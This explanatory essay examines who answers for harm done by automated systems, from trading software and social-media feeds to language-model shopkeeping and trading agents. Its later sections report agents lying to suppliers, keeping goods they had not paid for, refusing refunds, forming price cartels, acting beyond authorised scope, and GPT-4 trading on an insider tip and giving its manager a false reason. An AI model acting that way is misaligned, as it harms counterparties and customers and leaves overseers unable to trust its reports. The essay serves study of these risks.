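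The law often makes people answer for more than they can predict and control. An employer usually pays for harm that its staff do in the course of their work, although it can't predict everything they will do. The keeper of a tiger pays if it escapes and hurts someone, however strong the cage was. Legislators can likewise make companies pay for harm done by the software they use, because companies choose to use it, profit from it and can switch it off.

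Even under ordinary negligence law, a company can usually be held liable if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred and failed to take reasonable care. It doesn't need to have foreseen the exact decision that caused the harm. X's engineers may be unable to explain why Phoenix gave a post a 4 percent chance of a reply, but they could foresee that a large weight on replies would promote arguments.

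This reply to Matthias is more convincing about who should pay than about who deserves blame. Blame matters because some laws, such as those against fraud and many kinds of market manipulation, require proof of somebody's state of mind. A machine-learning program may do what these laws forbid without anyone having intended it.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes a person is blamed for harm they could have done little to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business.

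One accident Elish examined is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over without warning from a system that normally did most of the flying. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty in industrial plants about 25 years earlier.

Trading regulators have mostly avoided this mistake. The SEC charged Knight Capital rather than the technician who missed a server, and British regulators fined Citigroup rather than the trader who typed the wrong number. An employer can still dismiss the person involved, and has a reason to blame human error if the alternative is admitting that its system was badly designed.

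The buyer who approves 3,000 order lines a day would be easy to blame for an error she had little chance of catching. The log shows that she approved every line, including the one that went wrong, but it doesn't mention the manager who gave her so little time for each one.

### Knight's penalty and its chief executive's certificate

In October 2013, in the SEC's first case under the market access rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The rule requires a broker to have adequate controls, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight had intended the bad orders or could have predicted them. Knight lacked such controls; for instance, nothing compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had gone in.

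This kind of responsibility leaves few cases in which no one answers for the harm. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market-abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned. A firm can answer that question about a learned model without knowing how the model works, because a cap on total positions limits the damage.

The penalty was less than 3 percent of the $460 million that Knight lost on the trades. Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost. Within days the firm needed $400 million from outside investors, who received most of the company in return.

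The market access rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply, which is meant to make one person answerable for them. Knight's 2012 certificate left out that statement, and the SEC listed the omission among the firm's violations, but it charged only the company. Having to sign such a statement gives a chief executive a reason to ask whether it is true, but that reason is weaker if only the company is penalized when it is false.

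British financial firms must assign each area of their business to a named senior manager, whom regulators can penalise personally. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready.

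### Manipulation that nobody intended

The American ban on spoofing requires proof of intent, unlike rules about controls. Intent separates a spoofer from an honest market maker, who also cancels most orders but does so because prices have moved.

When people write a program's rules, its design can be evidence of what they intended. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal case under the ban on spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software whose large orders would act as decoys. It seems harder to prove what a programmer knew. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for the trader Navinder Sarao, but at Thakkar's trial in 2019 the judge threw out one charge, the jury couldn't agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped them.

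A learned program might have no such design to examine. Suppose a firm trains one by trial and error and rewards it only for profit. During training, the program offers to sell 2,000 shares. Other programs react to the apparent rush of sellers, and the price falls by 10p. The program then buys 500 shares and cancels its offer to sell. It has saved £50, so the training makes this sequence more likely. Nobody asked for decoy offers, and an engineer who looks only at the profits will think the program is working well.

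A prosecutor would then have to find a person with the necessary intent. The best candidate might be a manager who noticed the pattern and left the program running. This gives firms a reason not to look for such patterns. American regulators can reduce this problem by using broader anti-fraud rules, under which recklessness can be enough. A firm might well be reckless if it trained a program in a simulated market where spoofing was profitable and never checked whether the program had learned to do it.

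The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, a version of which Britain kept, relies more on effects. An order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Regulators can impose civil penalties without proving intent, though criminal cases generally require it. This can penalise traders for orders placed in good faith, so the regulation makes some allowance for traders who have legitimate reasons and follow accepted market practice.

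In 2018 the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a compromise. Courts would relax the requirement to prove intent when a company gave an opaque system a lot of freedom and little supervision, and keep the requirement when people could understand and control what the system did. This would at least reward companies that monitor their systems.

American price-fixing law would be even harder to apply to the programs that learned to hold back from competing in Dou and colleagues' simulation. Price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, and those programs never made one.

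### What B2C2's programmer knew

Courts have also had to decide what counts as knowledge when a program makes a contract. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker that traded there using software written mainly by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders.

In April 2017 a fault cut off Quoine's quoting program from prices on other exchanges, and most of the orders disappeared from Quoine's order book. Quoine's software then wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2's program, which had switched to a fallback price because it had too little market data. Boonen had set that price at 10 bitcoin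 for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But two programs had made the trades with no person involved at the time, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

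The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same outputs, and had no knowledge of their own. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had no such knowledge or intention, and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

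Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the court, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. A price 250 times too high is such an obvious error that he would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

The majority's test works less well for a price chosen by a neural network than for one a person typed in, because the programmer may never have considered the network's price. The less a trader's staff understood their software, the more easily the trader could keep a windfall. Mance's approach avoids this problem because it depends on how the trade would look to a person afterwards, but it makes automated bargains less certain. The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, so the case doesn't settle how courts should treat programs produced by machine learning.

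### Is a ranking the platform's own conduct?

Social-media companies have a defence in American law that trading firms lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The law does not address what happens when software recommends the post to millions of people.

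American federal appeals courts disagree about this, as Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* explains. *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) arose from the 2015 murder of nine people at a church in Charleston. The daughter of the church's murdered pastor argued that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the killer. The Fourth Circuit, which covers South Carolina and nearby states, dismissed her claims. It treated choosing what to show people as a publisher's work, whether an editor or a program does it. The judges acknowledged that Facebook directs harmful material to receptive users for profit, but said changing the law was up to Congress.

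In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, took the opposite view. TikTok's feed had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, to a ten-year-old girl who later died trying it. The court ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so it was not covered by a law that protects platforms from liability for information provided by others. The ruling did not make TikTok liable for her death, but it allowed her mother to pursue claims over the recommendation. The court suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

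The best argument for the Fourth Circuit's view is that a service has to put posts in some order, so the law would protect very little if choosing an order removed the protection. The best argument for the Third Circuit's view is that users supply the posts but don't set the objective used to rank them. No user of X, for example, decided that a reply is worth ten likes. The harm done by a dangerous video is hard to separate from the harm done by recommending it, because the video would not have hurt the girl if she had never seen it.

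If a feed is the platform's own speech, the platform may lose the protection of Section 230 but gain that of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, refused to block a state law that restricts addictive feeds for minors without parental consent, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. He compared a personalised feed to a mirror of the user's interests and concluded that it was not the platform's speech. Platforms may now cite this reasoning to claim Section 230's protection in other cases, because it treats the feed as other people's speech.

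The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023. State courts have begun to separate claims about posts from claims about design. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously rejected Meta's attempt to have the state's lawsuit dismissed, as Mondaq's *Commonwealth v. Meta* reports. In August Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a similar ruling from Nevada, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

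### The trials over addictive design

By August 2026, Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google faced more than 3,000 claims from young people and their families and over 1,300 from school districts, according to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US*. To avoid Section 230, the plaintiffs mostly target features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular posts.

| Case | Main claim | Result in 2026 | Amount | What happened next |
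|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman in Los Angeles | Negligent design harmed her mental health | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March | $6 million | Both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico, first trial | Meta misled the public about safety | Jury found against Meta in March | $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico, second trial | Meta's platforms are a public nuisance | Judge found against Meta in August | $567 million | Meta said it would appeal |
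| School district in Kentucky | Public nuisance | Four companies settled in May | $27 million | Next school trial due in February 2027 |
| States against Meta | Addictive design and deception | Meta settled in August, during the trial | $17–18 billion | $5 billion depends on other companies settling |
| Two teenagers in Los Angeles | Addictive design | All four companies settled by early November | Not reported | Next test trials due in March 2027 |

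The 20-year-old woman in the first Los Angeles case, whom the court identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. After a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused in June to order a new trial, and YouTube filed its notice of appeal less than a week after Meta did, AP (2026) reported.

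Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The experiments on feeds found small average effects, which don't contradict a verdict about one person. But the jury could not compare Kaley with an otherwise identical girl who had grown up without these features. One jury found the companies liable for her harm, which is weak evidence about teenagers in general.

New Mexico's first case was about what Meta had told the public. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. In the second case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the effects of Meta's platforms to pollution from a factory. His five-year decree requires the company to limit teenagers' monthly use and restrict their notifications, among other changes, according to Reuters'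 *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. He also ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

Biedscheid said that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). *The Pipe, Not The Posts* cites the same ruling for the view that Section 230 does not protect design and algorithms. Both accounts can be right if he thought Meta could be liable for harm from these features but that he could not order it to redesign them.

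Meta's settlement with the states is much larger. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, while Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, puts it at up to $18 billion and includes US territories. Seventeen billion dollars is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue and just over 1 percent of the most that the states in the trial had sought, $1.4 trillion. Meta agreed to cap children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. None of the terms Ortutay lists changes how Meta weighs predicted reactions when it ranks posts.

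Settlements compensate people and can change products quickly, but they don't establish whether the law required the compensation or the changes. The appeals from Los Angeles and New Mexico are more likely to do that.

People hurt by a platform's user have a harder case. On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of claims by survivors of a racist shooting in Buffalo in 2022 and families of the victims, who argued that addictive platforms had helped to radicalise the gunman. By four votes to three, the court found that they had not adequately alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of how Meta, Google, Reddit and others designed their platforms, as WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) reports. The court did not decide whether Section 230 protected those companies.

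One judge in the majority accepted that users harmed directly by a design might have a claim. John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, replied that the gunman could then sue over his addiction while his victims could not. The dissenting judges thought the families should have the chance to prove their case. The decision shows that a form of Matthias's gap can remain even when everyone agrees that a company chose its design, because negligence law won't make the company pay for a result that a court considers too remote for it to have foreseen.

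### An order binds the company whose software sent it

Responsibility is easiest to assign in automated ordering, because a retailer that sets up software to place orders has agreed in advance to be bound by them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Without this rule, a retailer could disown any order that turned out badly.

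If the shop with the wrong case size in its records orders 40 cases of oat milk instead of 40 cartons, it owes the supplier £480 instead of £40. It can't avoid paying by proving that nobody meant to buy so much, because the supplier had no way of knowing the order was a mistake.

The position changes if the supplier must have realised the order was a mistake. In the 1939 English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant the same price per skin. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. Because the two sides had always discussed prices per skin, the court found the buyer must have noticed the error and could not enforce the deal. A supplier that had received orders for 40 cartons every week for two years might similarly be unable to insist on one for 40,000.

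If both sides use software, there may be nobody to notice an unexpected action. A model law on automated contracting that a United Nations commission adopted in 2024 includes an optional rule for this case. Under the rule, a company can't rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the company knew, or should have known, this. The rule is closer to Mance's approach in *Quoine* than to the majority's, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer was thinking.

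Who bears a loss often depends on bargaining power as well as on who is legally liable under the contract. Suppose a retailer wrongly cancels a $500,000 order for beach chairs, and the supplier can resell them for only $350,000. American sales law would normally entitle the supplier to the $150,000 difference plus its extra costs. But large retailers often write terms that let them cancel before shipment, and a supplier that depends on one customer may not sue even if it would win.

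Britain's Groceries Supply Code of Practice partly corrects this imbalance. A large grocer must compensate suppliers for costs that result from its forecasting errors, even when its software made them. It is exempt if it prepared the forecast carefully, in good faith and after consulting the supplier, or if the contract clearly excludes compensation.

A retailer usually can't pass the loss on to the software's seller either. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at about what the customer paid, and the customer has normally entered the product data and chosen the settings itself. Nike and its software supplier, i2, blamed each other for the unwanted shoes, but Nike still had to sell them.

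### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it does not automatically cover social-media feeds, automated trading or automated ordering. Companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias.

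The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of essential services such as electricity, but not share trading or stock ordering. Knight's router would have fallen outside the Act anyway, because it followed rules that people had written. A retailer's ordering system could become high-risk if it also assigned tasks to warehouse workers according to their individual behaviour, but that would be because of its effect on the workers.

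In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social-media platforms to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The other EU institutions had not proposed this, and the final text of 2024 left it out. The Act does classify a system as high-risk if its builders intend it to influence how people vote, but a feed built for engagement doesn't have that purpose, even if it changes people's political views, as X's did. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. That ban could in principle cover a feed, but a regulator would have to show that ordinary ranking counts as manipulation.

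The omission matters little for trading because the EU's trading rules already require limits, monitoring and a kill switch. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, and they can face fines if they don't. But neither law requires a person to oversee the ranking as Article 14 describes.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may give more help to people harmed by software. It treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. That harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, a court can presume either one once the injured person has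 shown that it is likely.

A company couldn't defeat such a claim just because nobody understands its model. It could still argue that the harm came from the videos, which are not products, and a court would have to decide whether the feed that selected them was defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help an investor whose shares sold for a cent or a supplier left with a warehouse of beach chairs.

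## What changes when language-model agents trade and order

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Its owner states a goal in ordinary words and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it. The agent can do many kinds of things, whereas X's feed program can only rank posts, Knight Capital's router could only send share orders to exchanges, and a shop's ordering software can only send purchase orders.

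The agent works in a loop. Software gives the model a text containing the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, such as a web search for oat-milk wholesalers. Ordinary code runs the search, adds the results to the record and sends the longer text back to the model. An agent in charge of the oat milk might reorder at forty cartons, as the older rule did, but it might also e-mail a new supplier, haggle over the price, refund a customer or stop selling oat milk.

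*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make software more of an agent. The table applies them to the oat-milk rule and to an agent that runs a whole shop.

| Characteristic | Oat-milk rule | Shopkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: how much of the method the system must work out | None, since a person wrote the formula | Nearly all of it |
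| Directness of impact: how far it acts without a person in between | High, since it sends its own orders | Depends on which tools the owner provides |
| Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective | Low | High, if the owner asks for profit |
| Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time | Until the next delivery | Weeks or months |

The oat-milk rule is therefore autonomous but not much of an agent. Chan and colleagues draw the same distinction for factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

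### Claude runs a small shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let one of its Claude models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with its customers, Anthropic's staff, over a messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

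The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It told some customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and the agent quoted prices below what it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the agent said it would end discount codes but brought them back within days. Around 1 April it also claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

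A conventional ordering program could not have made most of these mistakes, because it doesn't negotiate or talk to customers. The agent did reorder products when they ran low, which older software already does.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase in December, by which time the shop had expanded to New York and London and was having almost no loss-making weeks. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent a customer database and added the cost of each item to its stock list. It had also required the agent to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. The agent's prices rose and its promised waits grew longer, but they were more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes that helped most, but it's unclear how much it achieved by itself, because Anthropic made several changes at once and customers had also begun to tire of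 asking for discounts.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of it. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it tended to miss what the shopkeeper missed. The merchandise agent, which had a separate job, was more useful.

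The shop did worse outside Anthropic. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a version with a starting balance of $1,000 and persuaded it to buy a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which ruined it financially. The reporters were trying to break it, as some real customers would.

### A simulated year of vending machines

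A real shop provides only one run of results, so it is hard to tell whether an agent did well through skill or luck. Andon Labs also built a simulation that many models can run repeatedly. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered or got stuck writing about irrelevant matters. The failures didn't cluster around the point where a model's working memory filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

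The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its machine's spot and must find suppliers, some of whom overcharge or go out of business. Customers may demand refunds. The agent is told that only the final bank balance counts. In a second test, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

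The table combines scores and observations from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
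| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

Agents have improved quickly. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same series as Grok 4.7, ended with an average of $35. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best score so far. Andon Labs calculated that figure without having people run the simulated business, so it is a rough guide to how much better an agent could do. Small differences between models may be due to luck, since Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

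Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs called a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or the model's written reasoning showed it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1.00. That supplier matched the invented price. The lie therefore increased the agent's score, but lying isn't necessary to do well, since the top model scored higher without it.

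### Language models in a supply chain

Vending-Bench has only one shop, so it can't test for the bullwhip effect, which needs several firms. The usual test is the beer game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another while only the retailer sees what customers buy. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025), Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play all four parts. The best arrangement cut total costs by up to 67 percent compared with student teams.

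People play this game very badly, so an agent can beat them without ordering well. In a 1989 study by John Sterman of MIT, human teams' costs were about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Cutting those costs by 67 percent would still leave them more than three times as high as the rule's. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different players and settings. But a retailer choosing new software needs to know whether the agent beats the formula the retailer already uses.

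Language models can also share people's biases. *AIM-Bench* (2025), by Xuhua Zhao and colleagues, tested several models on ordering problems and found both the bullwhip effect and a tendency to order too close to average demand. In the earlier newsvendor example, where average demand was 100 and the best stock was 126 if a shortage cost £18, a buyer with the second bias would order between those two numbers. An ordinary program using the newsvendor formula would order 126 every time.

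A language model may be better used to supply information the formula lacks, such as facts about the product and the calendar, as one did in Baek and colleagues' ordering game.

### Language models as traders

Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, built a simulated share market for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025). The market's order book works much like a real exchange's, and its traders are language models given written instructions. One might be told to buy when the price is below what the share is worth, another to follow recent price movements, and a third to quote prices to both buyers and sellers. Lopez-Lira sets the dividends, so he knows what the share is worth and can measure how far the price differs from that value.

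The agents followed the strategies in their instructions, and their trading produced price bubbles and other patterns seen in real markets. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could make many agents trade alike and destabilise a market. The study shows how agents respond to instructions and to one another, but it doesn't show that they would make money against today's trading firms.

In autumn 2025 a start-up called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks. Four lost money. The best gained about 22 percent and the worst lost more than 60 percent, but luck could account for much of the difference because the models traded with borrowed money over such a short period. Newer models have also replaced all six, so the results are limited evidence of how well current models trade.

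Profit figures alone would not show whether a trading agent had broken the rules or lied about its reasons. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. Its managers demanded better results, and a colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger. In most runs the model bought the shares, although its text showed that it knew management disapproved of insider trading. It then gave its manager a different reason for the purchase. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so how often it did this is weak evidence of how often they would.

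Regulators have mostly published warnings about such agents instead of new rules for them. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, wrote that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In the United States, FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what their users intended, or take so many steps that nobody could trace the outcome. It suggested that firms record agents' actions and restrict what they can do. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

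### What companies use today

Shops and brokers have adopted these agents much more slowly than the tests might suggest. Andon Labs piloted agents in real vending machines and reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. Anthropic's shop, a later pilot, did better, but people still stocked the shelves, checked purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals.

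Shopify and Priceline already serve customers with agents built on Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet*. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic published prebuilt code for other retailers, including a merchant agent that handles stock and prices. The code has no payment system or checkout. Publishing it counts as an announcement, and a retailer's use of it counts as a pilot until the agent spends the retailer's money without someone approving each purchase. Anthropic says the agents make shoppers 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase, but no independent party has checked this figure.

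*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) said that groups of advanced agents were already trading million-dollar assets, but that such groups were rare. Firms don't disclose how many of their orders come from language models, so there is no good public count for any exchange.

### The argument from the older systems

Few language-model agents are in use, so much of the case for worrying about them rests on what older software has done. Chan and colleagues begin with automated decision-making, which has already caused harm that builds up slowly or falls on people its owners did not consider. Agents also act without a person approving each step, and they choose their own methods, which gives their developers less control over what they do. Companies still have strong economic reasons to build them. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should anticipate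 the harm instead of waiting for it. They insist that people remain responsible for what software does even when it is called an agent, and they compare its owner to an employer who is liable for hiring carelessly.

Hammond and colleagues expect more companies to deploy agents that adapt and act without human approval, because these companies will have an advantage over those that keep a human in the loop. The agents will then increasingly deal with one another, and an error that is tolerable in one agent may grow as others react to it. They cite Kirilenko and colleagues' research on the Flash Crash as an example. Agents may also fail to coordinate on a shared goal, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude when their owners' customers need them to compete. Making each agent faithful to its own user would not prevent this, since the users' interests conflict.

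Developers mostly test agents one at a time, which can't reveal problems that arise only when agents interact. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found no paper in its collection that was mainly about safety when several AI systems interact, though it notes that this result understates the companies' work on the subject.

This kind of argument is only as strong as the resemblance between the old systems and the new ones. Chan and colleagues could not check that resemblance directly in 2023, because the most agentic systems had seen little public use. Tests since then make it possible to check parts of the resemblance.

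### Where the comparison holds

Language-model agents act more slowly than trading programs. A model may take seconds to write a message, while a race between trading programs on the London Stock Exchange lasts millionths of a second. A person watching one agent could therefore sometimes stop a bad purchase, but still can't keep up with everything the agent does. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (each about three quarters of an English word) in a Vending-Bench run. At 250 words a minute, reading the shortest run would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. As Bainbridge observed of process plants, the supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

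The danger from interaction also applies to language-model agents, and may be worse if many companies build them on the same few models. Suppose 100 shops each have a 1 percent chance in any week of misreading a delivery notice and ordering twice. If the errors are independent, their wholesaler gets about one double order a week. If all the shops use the same model and get the same confusing notice, the wholesaler may get 100 double orders at once and pass a much larger swing in orders on to the manufacturer. Anthropic raised this possibility after its first shop experiment, and its chief-executive agent later gave a small example of two agents with the same weaknesses.

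Collusion between language-model agents may leave written evidence. The simulated traders learned to hold back from competing without communicating, but Opus 5 and its rivals in the Arena could write to each other, so an investigator could find a proposal to form a cartel in their messages. Language-model agents might also learn to collude without communicating.

Agents can also pursue a measurable substitute for what their owners want. A feed that maximises clicks may leave its users angry, and an agent that maximises its bank balance may refuse refunds that a sensible shopkeeper would pay. A feed's weights show what it is maximising, but an owner who reads an agent's instructions can't be sure what it will pursue. Anthropic told its first shopkeeping agent to make a profit, but the agent gave away stock. Anthropic suspects that the model's earlier training to be helpful outweighed the instruction.

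### Where it breaks down

When the E-mini's price collapsed in 2010, the exchange could stop everyone from trading it for five seconds. Agents that buy and sell by e-mail, on websites and through many companies' software have no shared exchange. The nearest equivalent is the company that provides a model. It could suspend the model and halt every agent that runs on its servers. That would also halt agents that were doing unrelated, useful work, and it would not affect agents built on models that anyone can download and run.

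Switching off one agent can also leave more commitments in place than switching off a trading program, because an exchange can cancel the program's outstanding orders. If a shopkeeping agent has accepted quotes from three suppliers by e-mail, turning it off does not cancel those purchases, and its owner may have to pay for all of them.

Numeric limits still work for some things. A spending cap would have stopped the *Wall Street Journal*'s agent from buying a PlayStation. But many harmful actions involve ordinary amounts. In Anthropic's second phase, an employee proposed fixing a price of 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. The contract was worth $260, which almost any limit would allow. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When GPT-4 bought shares on a secret tip, the order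 could likewise have been a normal size at a normal price. Opus 5.5's false claim about the price of soda made its next bill smaller.

An owner can instead limit the kinds of action an agent can take. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent no way to make payments, so a person always checked a purchase first. E-mail is harder to limit, because a shop needs to write to its suppliers and a simple filter can't distinguish a true price from an invented one. Limits on access can also fail. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

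Agents leave a record in words, which is one advantage over a ranking model such as Phoenix, whose predictions come with no explanation. Andon Labs used this kind of record to compare the price an agent had paid with the price it claimed to have paid. Investigators need the whole record, including the results from each tool, because an agent's own report can leave things out, as GPT-4's clearly written report to its manager left out the tip.
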